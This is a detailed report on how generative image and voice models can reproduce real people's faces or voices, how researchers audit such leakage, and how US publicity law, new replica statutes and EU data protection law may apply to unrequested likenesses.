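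| Synthetic dataset | Real photos | Used to make the dataset? | SO for images | SO for identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Only the first three comparisons had an identity score above 50. In all three, the real photos had been used in making the synthetic dataset, so no false leaks remained.

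The CemiFace result also showed that leaks can come through a generator's inputs. The generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, for which the identity score was only 44.4. It also receives a face embedding that specifies whom to draw, and the high score was for WebFace4M, the collection those embeddings came from. Borsukiewicz and colleagues then found that five of the 55 pictures of each CemiFace identity were copies of real photos. Without these, the identity score was still about 89 and the image score about 49 (they print 0.89 and 0.49, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1). Single pictures were therefore no closer to real people than chance would suggest, but the average of an invented person's pictures was much closer.

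A score below 50 doesn't rule out leaks, because SO is an average over the whole dataset. Suppose invented faces score 15 and leaked faces score 95. If a tenth of the faces are leaks, SO is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 95 = 23. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real photos into a synthetic dataset and confirmed that SO rises linearly with the share of real photos. To find individual leaks, they recommend inspecting the closest pairs by eye.

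Errors in the collections of real photos can also hide leaks. If a collection lists one person under two names, the software treats two photos of that person as a close match between strangers, which raises the threshold a synthetic face must exceed to count as a likely leak.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also checked whether each synthetic face was similar to one real person or to several. The ten real photos most similar to a synthetic face usually showed six to eight different people. In most datasets, a single person dominated the ten photos for fewer than 5% of the synthetic faces. This suggests that most of the faces are blends, although a face can also be similar to several people because it looks ordinary.

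### Patients the generator never saw

Scaled Overlap takes its reference from the real photos it is testing. A better reference is a group of similar people whose photos the developer kept out of training. The developer measures how close each generated face is to its nearest training photo, and does the same for each held-out photo. Because the held-out people aren't in the training photos, their matches show how much resemblance arises by chance. If the generated faces match the training photos more often than the held-out ones do, the generator has probably leaked someone.

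In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues used this test on the generator of patients' faces in *FaceKit*, a toolkit for studying rare genetic diseases. Many of these diseases change the face in recognizable ways. Doctors and researchers can use the generator to make extra training pictures, so a leak could reveal that a real person has a particular disease.

The researchers had trained the generator they planned to release on all 4,559 of their photos, which left none for comparison. They therefore trained a second generator in the same way on 3,602 photos of 2,547 patients, and held out 957 photos of 661 other patients. They had to keep all of a patient's photos in the same group, because otherwise a held-out photo could match a training photo by showing the same person.

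The researchers then generated 4,785 images, 4,746 of which had a detectable face. They compared each of these faces, and each held-out photo, only with training photos of patients who had the same disease, because unrelated patients with the same disease can look alike.

Instead of choosing a threshold in advance, Chen and colleagues took it from the held-out photos. For the 5% level, for instance, they chose the distance at which 5% of the held-out photos had a match in the training data. If the generator leaked no one, about 5% of the generated faces or fewer should have a match at that distance. They repeated the test with three face recognition networks and with LPIPS, a measure of how similar two whole pictures look:

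| Held-out photos with a match | Generated, ArcFace | Generated, AdaFace | Generated, LVFace | Generated, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.65% | 0.78% | 0.65% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 6.09% | 7.42% | 6.01% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% | 26.4% |

Generated faces matched training patients less often than real strangers did on all three face recognition networks. An ordinary fixed threshold would have given a very different impression. The ArcFace threshold at the 20% level is a cosine similarity of about 0.46, so with a fixed threshold of 0.4, at least a fifth of the held-out patients would have "matched" a stranger.

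This is good evidence that the generator doesn't reproduce patients' faces on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it never reproduces any. At the 1% level, 0.17% of the generated faces is about eight pictures, compared with the 47 expected by chance. If the generator had also produced 20 recognizable pictures of one patient, the share would have risen only to about 0.6%, and the test would still have found no excess, even though the leak would be just as serious for that patient.

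The low numbers may also have a technical cause. Chen and colleagues found that face recognition networks could easily separate generated faces from real ones as groups. Generated faces may therefore be farther from all real photos for reasons unrelated to identity, which could hide a small excess.

Chen and colleagues ran a second comparison that is less vulnerable to this problem, because it measures how close the generated faces are to both the training photos and the held-out photos. A positive difference means the faces are closer to the training photos. The difference was 0.013 for ArcFace, 0.020 for AdaFace and 0.012 for LVFace, but only the AdaFace result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers interpret that result as a slight shift toward the training set as a whole. This is plausible for such a small difference, but the AdaFace result still means the evidence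 isn't uniformly negative.

They also found no trend toward more leakage in diseases with fewer patients, where a generator might rely more on each photo. The comparison covered 50 diseases with between 13 and 242 training patients, but the four smallest groups were too small to rule out such a trend.

The result applies directly only to the second generator. The released one has the same design but was trained on more photos, including those of the held-out patients. Chen and colleagues stress that their audit isn't a formal privacy guarantee, since a better network or a more determined attacker might find something they missed.

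A generator can also reveal where its training data came from without reproducing anyone's face. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained face recognition networks on synthetic faces and used them to infer which of seven real datasets each synthetic dataset came from. They were right in 54.5% of cases. Knowing the source doesn't identify any individual, but it would matter to patients if the source were a hospital's records.

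### Using the test on text-to-image models

FaceKit's generator draws a random patient for a given disease, whereas a text-to-image model accepts any phrase, and a particular phrase can make the same person appear repeatedly. A test that averages over thousands of random prompts could miss a face that appears mainly for the prompt "Unisex T-Shirt", so researchers need to compare results for each prompt, or at least for groups of similar prompts.

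Finding held-out people is also harder, because a model that has learned from billions of web images has probably seen most celebrities. One option is people who became famous only after the training data ends, like the recent politicians in the study by Verma and colleagues, but some of them may already have had photos online. The held-out people should also resemble the training group in sex, age and ethnicity, and the gallery should hold the same number of photos of each person. Otherwise one group could get more false matches for reasons unrelated to the generator.

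Suppose 2,000 generated faces produce 260 matches with 1,000 people in the training data and 200 matches with 1,000 comparable people outside it. The 200 matches are chance resemblances, so the best estimate is that about 60 of the 260 come from leakage, though the test doesn't show which ones.

Repetition can help to identify a leak. If the prompt "a famous pop-star" produces the same singer from many different random starts, the matches are unlikely to be separate coincidences. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, two unrelated invented faces would both match a given celebrity only once in 100 million tries. But pictures from the same prompt may be related, because a model can keep generating one invented face. If that face happens to look like a singer, all of the pictures will match her. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as a distinctive detail copied from her photos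 or a comparison with a version of the model trained without them.

### What a face score leaves out

A face embedding usually comes from a tight crop of the face. Chen and colleagues, for instance, aligned each face by five points and reduced it to 112 by 112 pixels. Such a crop leaves out clothing, body tattoos, the setting and most of the hair, all of which can help people recognize someone.

A friend might recognize the stranger in the blue T-shirt by the haircut and pose, even if a face recognition network finds no match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that these networks make more errors when a face is distorted, partly covered or seen from an extreme angle.

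Details other than the face can also show that a match is false. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when US police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking because of a false face recognition match. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests caused by false face matches.

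Measures that compare whole pictures capture some of what face embeddings miss, but they are worse at telling people apart. By LPIPS, FaceKit's generated pictures were closer to the training photos than the held-out photos were at every level above 1%. At the 5% level, 8.6% of the generated pictures had a match. But LPIPS scored two photos of the same patient almost the same as photos of two different patients. Chen and colleagues concluded that the generator had picked up the general look of the photos, such as their lighting and texture. That is a reasonable explanation for an average difference, but a copied background or shirt could also produce closer matches, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

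Human judges can consider the face and everything around it, but they may see a likeness too readily. Someone shown a generated face beside its closest training photo already expects a resemblance. A fairer test would mix in pairs that use the closest photo of someone left out of the training data, without telling the judges which pairs are which. If the judges report a match equally often in both kinds of pair, chance resemblance is enough to explain their answers.

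## Does an unrequested likeness violate the right of publicity?

A person who can show that a model learned her face still has to show that someone broke a law. In the United States, the most relevant law is usually the right of publicity, a person's right to control how others use her name, voice or likeness. It is mainly state law, and courts developed it in cases against advertisers and merchandisers, who usually knew whose identity they were using. But when a generic prompt produces a real person's face, neither the user nor the developer meant to depict anyone in particular.

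California, where many of the leading cases arose, recognizes the right under both common law and statute. Under the common law, which judges developed, a claimant has to prove that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that the use injured her. The advantage can be commercial "or otherwise", according to *Ross v. Roberts*, a 2013 decision quoted by the legal research company Alexi. The statute, *Civil Code section 3344*, dates from 1971. It applies to anyone who, without prior consent, "knowingly uses" another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell something.

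### Identifiable without a name or a face

Three decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how little of a person has to appear. The first, from 1974, concerned a television commercial for Winston cigarettes that showed racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car. Viewers couldn't make out his face, and the tobacco company had changed the car's number from 11 to 71. But the car kept its unusual striping, and some people recognized it and inferred that he was driving. The court held that he could be identifiable from the car alone.

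In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to imitate Midler's recording as closely as she could. Midler lost her claim under section 3344 because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* therefore explains that "voice" in the statute means a person's actual voice, not an imitation. But the court allowed her common-law claim because the agency had deliberately imitated a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

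In *White v. Samsung* (1992), Vanna White, who turned the letters on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued over a Samsung advertisement. It showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry next to a game board like the one on the show. The court ruled that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under the statute, but it let her common-law claim go ahead because viewers would know the robot was meant to be her.

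These decisions should help someone whose tattoo, haircut or pose appears in a generated picture without her face. But in each case the advertiser had chosen to keep or create the identifying details. A generator could put a blond woman beside a game board without anyone intending to refer to White, and the three decisions don't settle whether that would violate her right of publicity.

Section 3344 treats a person in a photograph as "readily identifiable" when someone looking at it with the naked eye can reasonably tell that the person shown is the one complaining. A face recognition score can support the claim, but the test is whether people recognize her.

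Chance resemblance is harder to fit into these rules. If a shop uses a photo of one woman, another woman who looks just like her has no claim, because the photo shows someone else. That reasoning doesn't apply to a generated face, which isn't a photo of anyone. A court could treat the face as a woman's likeness whenever her friends recognize her in it, or it could require some connection to her, such as her photos in the training data. The second approach seems to fit the common-law claim better, because an invented face that resembles her by accident doesn't use anything of hers.

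### Use, advantage, consent and harm

Someone who generates a picture, looks at it and deletes it has hardly used anyone's identity, and section 3344 wouldn't apply because there is no product or advertisement. Selling a shirt with the picture on it does use the person's identity in the ordinary sense, even if the seller doesn't know who the person is.

It is easier to prove that a seller gained an advantage from using someone's likeness when that person is famous. If a poster generated from the prompt "a famous pop-star" shows a real singer, her fans may buy it because they recognize her, even though the seller never intended this. When the face belongs to a private person, the seller can argue that any face would have sold as many posters.

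Courts have sometimes found commercial value in ordinary people's identities. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge in California let Facebook users sue over advertisements that showed their names and photos to their friends. However, those advertisements were valuable because the friends knew the people in them, and a poster's buyers have probably never met the woman it shows.

Consent covers only the uses a person agreed to. A catalog model may have signed a release that covers only one shop's listings. A release that allows almost any use in any medium could defeat her claim. If the image service never had her consent, its agreement with the user can't supply it.

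The harm can be a lost fee, damage to a reputation, or distress. Section 3344 sets minimum damages of $750, which helps people who can't prove much financial loss. The person can also recover any profits the defendant made from the use.

### Does the defendant have to know?

In *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court explained that the statutory claim under section 3344 requires a knowing use, but that mistake and inadvertence are no defense to the common-law claim. For the common-law rule, the court relied on a 1955 case in which a copier company had listed a lawyer among its satisfied customers, although he had returned its machine.

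This makes the common-law claim more promising for an unrequested likeness, at least when the picture shows the person's actual face. The claim is less clear for imitations. The *Midler* court emphasized deliberate imitation and did not extend its ruling to every imitation of a voice in an advertisement, so a defendant could argue that the ruling doesn't cover accidental ones.

The meaning of "knowingly" is also unclear. A shop that prints a generated picture knows it is using the picture, but it may not know that the picture shows a real person. This difference rarely matters with an ordinary photo, because everyone knows that a photo of a woman shows a real woman. The statute refers to knowingly using "another's" likeness, which suggests that the shop must at least know the likeness is of a real person. Once that person complains and provides good evidence, the shop can hardly claim ignorance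 about later sales.

California's separate statute on dead celebrities omits the word "knowingly." The version the California Supreme Court quoted in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001) applies to "any person who uses" a dead personality's likeness on products. A shop that unknowingly sold a shirt with a dead film star's face would therefore lack a defense it would have if the star were alive.

### Three disputes over synthetic voices

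In each of the best-known recent disputes, a real person objected to a synthetic voice that the company hadn't presented as that person's.

David Greene, a former host of the public radio program *Morning Edition*, first heard of Google's NotebookLM in the fall of 2024, when a former colleague emailed him to ask whether he had licensed his voice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NotebookLM turns documents into a podcast with synthetic hosts. Greene thought the male host copied even his verbal tics, and in an interview quoted by TheWrap, he described himself as "completely freaked out."

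Greene sued Google in California in January 2026. He alleges that Google used his voice without permission to develop the product and deliberately made the host sound like him. Google denies the allegations and says the voice is a paid actor's, according to the OECD's *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft* (2026).

Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal copyright law overrode Greene's claims because they depended on the copying of his recordings. The court disagreed and sent the case back to state court (Loeb & Loeb, *Greene v. Google LLC*, 2026). The court reasoned that Greene was objecting to the product's voice, not to the copying of a particular recording. It also rejected Google's argument that *Midler* applies only to human imitators. It did not rule on Google's request to dismiss the case or on whether the voice resembles Greene's closely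 enough.

Greene alleges deliberate copying, but the resemblance could have other causes. If Google's account is correct, the actor may sound like Greene. Or a model could have learned Greene's way of speaking from training recordings and reproduced it without anyone at Google intending it, which would be identity leakage. Lawyers Scott Hervey and Richard Buckley, in Weintraub Tobin's *The Briefing* (2026), expect Google's training data and "knowing use" to be central to the case.

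*Lehrman v. Lovo* involves a much clearer allegation of deliberate copying. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, in May 2024. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), they allege that Lovo deceived them into providing recordings, cloned their voices, used the clones in its own advertising and offered them to customers. Lovo gave the voices invented names, so a customer could choose one without knowing it came from a real person.

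In July 2025, a federal court in New York let the actors' publicity claims against Lovo continue. It treated a voice clone as a recognizable representation of a person's identity, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). The court rejected Lovo's argument that the state's newer rules on replicas of dead performers implied that living people had no such protection.

The actors' copyright claims about the clones failed because copyright protects a particular recording, not the qualities of a voice. The court also dismissed their claim about training for lack of detail but let them refile it, as Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains. The ruling determined which claims could continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

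The dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI apparently never reached a court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson in 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024, after OpenAI demonstrated a voice called Sky, she complained that it sounded eerily like her. On the day of the demonstration, Altman had posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI system. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said it was the natural voice of another actor, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson.

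Even if Sky was another actor's natural voice, OpenAI might still have violated Johansson's right of publicity, because the singer in Midler's case had also used her own voice. OpenAI's intention would have mattered more. If the company had chosen the actor because she sounded like Johansson, or directed her to sound like Johansson, the case would have resembled Midler's. Without that intention, it would be hard to justify stopping an actor from selling her own voice because a more famous actor sounded similar.

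No court in these disputes has ruled on a likeness that neither the user nor the developer foresaw. But the *Greene* and *Lovo* decisions show that courts will apply publicity law to synthetic voices, even when the product doesn't use the person's name.

### The user, the service and the developer

Three parties could be sued over an unrequested likeness: the user who publishes the picture, the service that generated it, and the developer that trained the model. Sometimes one company is both service and developer. In CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), representatives of technology companies opposed a California bill on replicas and argued that the law should distinguish between these roles, since any of them could be responsible depending on the circumstances.

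The user who sells the picture is the easiest to sue, because they chose to put it on a product and earned money from it. Under the common law, an honest mistake may not protect them, even though they often had no practical way to discover whose face it was.

A service can argue that it sells the ability to make pictures and gains nothing from one woman's face. She can reply that each picture is part of what the service sells. But under section 3344 she would also have to show that the service knowingly used her likeness. A complaint that the prompt "Unisex T-Shirt" sometimes produces her face would alert the service to the risk, but not to which future pictures will show her.

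Of the defendants, the developer used her photos most directly, but a claim over training faces an extra obstacle. Federal copyright law overrides some state claims that amount to complaints about copying a work. In the Ninth Circuit, it does so only if the claim concerns the kind of subject matter that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Greene avoided this problem because his claims concerned his voice in general.

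A catalog model whose photo the generator reproduced almost exactly might find it harder to keep copyright law from overriding her publicity claim. The close match is her best evidence that the image came from the training data, but it also makes her complaint look like one about copying a photo, and the copyright probably belongs to the photographer or the shop. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law overrode former college athletes' claims over the sale of photos of them for personal use. The court distinguished this from using someone's likeness on merchandise or in advertising. Copyright law would therefore be less likely to override a complaint about a generated face on a shirt than one about the training itself.

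### Defenses

The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words, so courts have to weigh the right of publicity against free expression. California courts mainly use the transformative use test, which comes from *Comedy III*. In that case, an artist had sold shirts and prints with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The California Supreme Court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was raw material for something new or the main substance of the work, and ruled against the artist.

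A photorealistic portrait of a singer would probably fail this test, but a large, imaginative scene with her as one of many figures might pass. The test mostly concerns the finished work, so it makes little difference that the user didn't ask for her.

For close cases, the court also suggested asking whether a work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the work is generally transformative enough to be protected. Someone who sells a picture of an unknown woman could argue that none of its value comes from fame. But the court designed the test for celebrities, and applying it this way would give private people less protection than celebrities.

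Section 3344 doesn't require consent for uses connected with news, public affairs or sports broadcasts, or with political campaigns. This exemption makes sense for an accurate report that shows a fake picture to explain it, but makes little sense for the fake picture itself, such as the one NewsGuard obtained of the real anchor Nicolle Wallace presenting a false story.

A brief or minor appearance can also be a defense. Section 3344 doesn't let people sue over a group photo if they appear only as members of a crowd, for example at a sporting event. However, the statute describes them as being present when the photo was taken. Nobody in a generated crowd was present for a photo, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy.

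Online services may also rely on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally protects them from liability for content that others provide. The law makes an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether this includes state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit read the exception as covering only federal intellectual property in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007). But the Third Circuit allowed a publicity claim in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) by a news anchor whose photo had appeared in dating advertisements.

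An image generator may not qualify for this protection, because it helps create the content. That argument is especially strong when nobody requested the likeness, as when a user types "woman in a raincoat" and the system supplies a real woman's face.

### What the newer replica laws cover

Since 2024, lawmakers have written rules specifically for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a real person. These rules generally define a replica by how it looks or sounds, not by why someone made it. An accidental likeness can therefore qualify, but that doesn't settle whether anyone is liable for it.

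| Law | Can it cover an accidental likeness? | Must the defendant know? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, living people | Yes, on products or in advertising | Yes | In force, with replica wording from January 2027 |
| California, replicas of dead personalities | Yes, in audiovisual works and sound recordings | The rule doesn't mention knowledge | In force |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Yes | Yes | In force since July 2024 |
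| New York, living people | Yes, in advertising or trade | Only for extra damages | In force |
| New York, replicas of dead performers | Yes | Yes | In force since December 2025 |
| Federal NO FAKES Act | Yes | Yes, or receive a notice in the case of some online services | Not passed |

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, or ELVIS Act, covers a simulated voice if listeners can readily identify it as a particular person's. Someone who makes a voice or likeness available to the public can be liable even without advertising anything, but only if they know the real person didn't authorize it. A user who thinks the face is invented lacks that knowledge.

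The act also covers tools, but only those whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness. An app that clones one singer could qualify, but a general image generator that occasionally produces her likeness almost certainly couldn't. The rule also requires knowledge. The act relaxes that standard only for the owners of advertising media, who can be liable if they reasonably should have known about an unauthorized use.

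Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newest change, SB 1111, on September 30, 2026, as part of a package announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), "voice or likeness" in section 3344 includes a highly realistic digital replica that people can readily identify. The bill sets no starting date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closes the gap that defeated Midler's statutory claim, at least for realistic synthetic voices, but it keeps the word "knowingly".

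The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026) reports that the bill's author wanted to hold AI users accountable for deepfakes, most of which she described as sexually explicit and aimed at women. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill because it required a consumer warning. The new law also extends criminal rules on false impersonation to replicas, but only when someone intends to impersonate another person, which excludes an accidental likeness.

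In 2024, California's AB 1836 added a rule on replicas of dead personalities. Wolff explains in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* that someone who produces or distributes an unauthorized replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording can owe $10,000 or more. A generated video with an unrequested dead film star could be an audiovisual work, but a still picture on a poster isn't.

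New York's older law protecting living people requires written consent to use a person's name, portrait, picture or voice in advertising or trade, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. Someone can violate this law unknowingly. Knowledge matters only for exemplary damages, which a jury can add as punishment. New York can therefore be stricter than section 3344 toward someone who sells a likeness by accident.

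New York's new wording on digital replicas applies only to dead performers who lived in the state. It took effect when the governor signed it on December 11, 2025, according to the law firm MSK. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), a defendant is liable only if it knew both that it was using a digital replica and that the rights holder hadn't authorized it.

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country, famous or not, a right over realistic replicas of their voice and appearance. It has appeared in four versions in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on June 18, 2026, although three senators raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Congress still hadn't passed the bill on November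 21, when Bryan Lourd, who runs a large talent agency, urged lawmakers to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a replica as a newly created, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual. The definition covers only works in which the individual did not actually appear and versions of real works whose fundamental character has been materially altered.

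This definition could treat leaks oddly. A new picture of a singer at a bus stop easily fits it, but a near-exact copy of a real photo may not, because the person did appear in the original and nothing important has changed. A template copy falls in between. Replacing one floral print with another is a minor change, but putting an extremist slogan on the wearer's shirt might alter the photo's fundamental character.

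A person or company that published a replica would be liable only if they knew it was an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided knowing. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would be liable only if they had received a notice or a court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. A seller that isn't an online service could escape liability by removing the picture as soon as feasible after learning about it.

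The bill would give general image generators strong protection, because toolmakers would be liable only if a tool is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Using a tool to remove content also wouldn't by itself prove that a service knew of a particular violation, so a service would have less reason to fear that an output classifier could be used as evidence against it.

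Critics think the bill would still restrict too much speech. In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The bill exempts news, satire, commentary and fleeting uses, but a site that receives a complaint may find it safer to remove a picture than to judge whether the face is a replica, an exempt use or a coincidence.

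### A private person on a poster

Suppose a small California shop asks an image generator for a "photo of a woman in a yellow raincoat", prints the result as a poster, and sells 150 copies at $25 each. A woman who once modeled for a rainwear catalog recognizes herself and writes to the shop. She encloses the catalog photo, which shows the same face, haircut and pose. The shop ignores her and sells another 50 copies.

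The matching haircut and pose make a coincidence unlikely, but section 3344 probably wouldn't apply to the first 150 sales, because the shop had no reason to think the woman was real. For the 50 later sales, she could recover the $750 minimum, assuming she can't prove larger losses, plus whatever part of the shop's profit came from using her likeness. If the shop made $6 on each sale, that profit was $300. The shop would argue that little of it came from her likeness, because most buyers just wanted a picture of a raincoat.

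So she would receive at most $1,050, unless the court added punitive damages. The winner can also recover attorney's fees, which makes a small claim affordable if she wins, but if she loses she could have to pay the shop's lawyers as well as her own, which would be very expensive. She could also ask the court to order the shop to stop the sales. If the court granted a temporary order, the shop would normally have two business days to comply.

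Under the common law, she could challenge all 200 sales, since a mistake is no defense. But she would have to show that the shop benefited from her identity and that she was injured, and the shop would claim that the poster is protected expression. Its argument that the poster is transformative would be fairly weak because the portrait is plain and realistic, though her lack of fame helps the shop.

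Large awards are possible but hard to keep. Russell Christoff, a model, discovered in 2002 that Nestlé had been using his photo on coffee labels for years. An employee had assumed the company had the right to use it. A jury awarded Christoff more than $15 million, mostly from Nestlé's profits, but an appeals court overturned the award.

In New York, the shop's ignorance wouldn't protect it from ordinary liability, but the poster might count as art rather than trade. In 2006, a New York court dismissed a claim by Erno Nussenzweig, a private man whom the photographer Philip-Lorca diCorcia had secretly photographed in Times Square. The court treated the prints as art even though diCorcia had sold them for thousands of dollars each. A mass-produced poster is less obviously art, and printing the same face on a raincoat label would be much more clearly commercial.

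Tennessee's rule on publishing a likeness would probably apply only to sales after her letter. The same would be true of the NO FAKES Act if Congress passed it, and a shop that removed the poster promptly might owe nothing. The version introduced in May 2026 would set minimum damages of $5,000 per work for an individual seller and $25,000 for a company that isn't an online service, so her claim would be worth far more than the $1,050 in California.

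Her claims against the image service and the developer would be weaker under all of these laws. Neither company sold the poster or knew that the picture showed her, and a general image generator isn't designed to reproduce one identified person. If she won an order against the shop, it would remove the poster from sale, but the model could still generate her face for other people who asked for a yellow raincoat.

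## Do data protection and likeness laws elsewhere apply?

If the woman on the raincoat poster lived in Europe, she could also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Her rights against the model's developer would depend mostly on whether a model that can reproduce her contains her personal data. If it does, the developer needs a legal basis for running the model as well as for training it. Otherwise, she can object only to the original collection of her photos and to the pictures the model generates.

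The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A photo of a recognizable face qualifies even without a name beside it.

### When is a model anonymous?

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters in a different form, and someone may still be able to extract it.

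Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone with direct access to the model could extract the data of any person in the training set. The likelihood that a user could obtain that data through queries, "intentionally or not", must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the technology available.

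Ordinary prompts matter because they take less effort than any other means. A user could type "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" without any interest in the training data, so a developer couldn't dismiss that prompt by arguing that hardly anyone would search for copied photos on the scale that Carlini and colleagues did. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail the test on this evidence alone, but it is less clear whether newer models would.

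The user doesn't need to know whose face it is, as long as someone could reasonably find out, for example with an image search.

The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", but because the test applies to each person, a low average across people isn't enough. Suppose a service makes ten million pictures a day and one woman's face appears in one of every million. The service would make ten pictures of her a day, but a sample of 5,000 random pictures would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including her.

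The company has to provide the evidence. The EDPB lists tests for copying and for several kinds of deliberate attack, but warns that passing them shows resistance only to the attacks the company tried. If the documentation doesn't convince a regulator that the company took effective measures, the regulator can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

An output classifier can make users less likely to obtain someone's face, but it doesn't stop a person who has the model's files. It is therefore harder to show that a model is anonymous if anyone can download it than if only a company's employees can access it.

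The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats some models as never anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. It also says personal data can include inaccurate information, so a generated picture of a singer at a bus stop she never visited can still be her personal data.

The opinion guides regulators, but courts can disagree with it.

### The opposing view from Hamburg

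Five months earlier, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that such models store no personal data.

The Hamburg DPA's main argument concerns tokens, the short pieces into which a language model splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model uses the same pieces in unrelated words. It learns how likely one piece is to follow another in a given context. The DPA contrasts tokens with items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or their property.

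The authority also doubts that extraction proves storage. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and reproducing training data typically takes a targeted attack that needs expertise, money and access to the training data to check the results. Such an attack might be illegal in Germany, and EU case law disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort.

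The Hamburg DPA limited its conclusion to language models, and its reasoning only partly applies to faces. Like a language model, an image model stores numbers that mean nothing individually, but so does a JPEG file, which records a photo as coefficients for small blocks of pixels. Nobody would call a JPEG portrait anonymous for that reason. The Hamburg DPA anticipates a similar comparison with encryption and replies that no key can restore a model's whole training set. This is true, but the woman in the catalog cares about one photo, and Somepalli and colleagues found that a specific caption can work much like a key to one image.

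The argument about attacks is even weaker for faces, because the T-shirt prompt requires no expertise and an image search can find the source. A face also tends to identify someone more reliably than a name many people share.

Here too, an invented face that happens to resemble someone doesn't show that the model contains her data. She would still need evidence such as a matching pose and background.

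VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that whether a model holds personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. On this view, a furniture company that uses a model only to draw rugs might hold no personal data, while a public service running the same model would.

The position of Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, seems closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. When it opened a consultation on the subject in July 2025, it stated that AI models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data (BfDI, 2025).

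The Hamburg DPA accepts that the GDPR covers training and output, so the woman could still complain about pictures of herself. But under its view, she couldn't demand a change to the model, and a company using someone else's model wouldn't have to worry about whether the model was trained lawfully.

### Two copyright rulings, a week apart

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich considered whether a model contains the material it was trained on. Both cases concerned copyright rather than personal data, but the question is similar.

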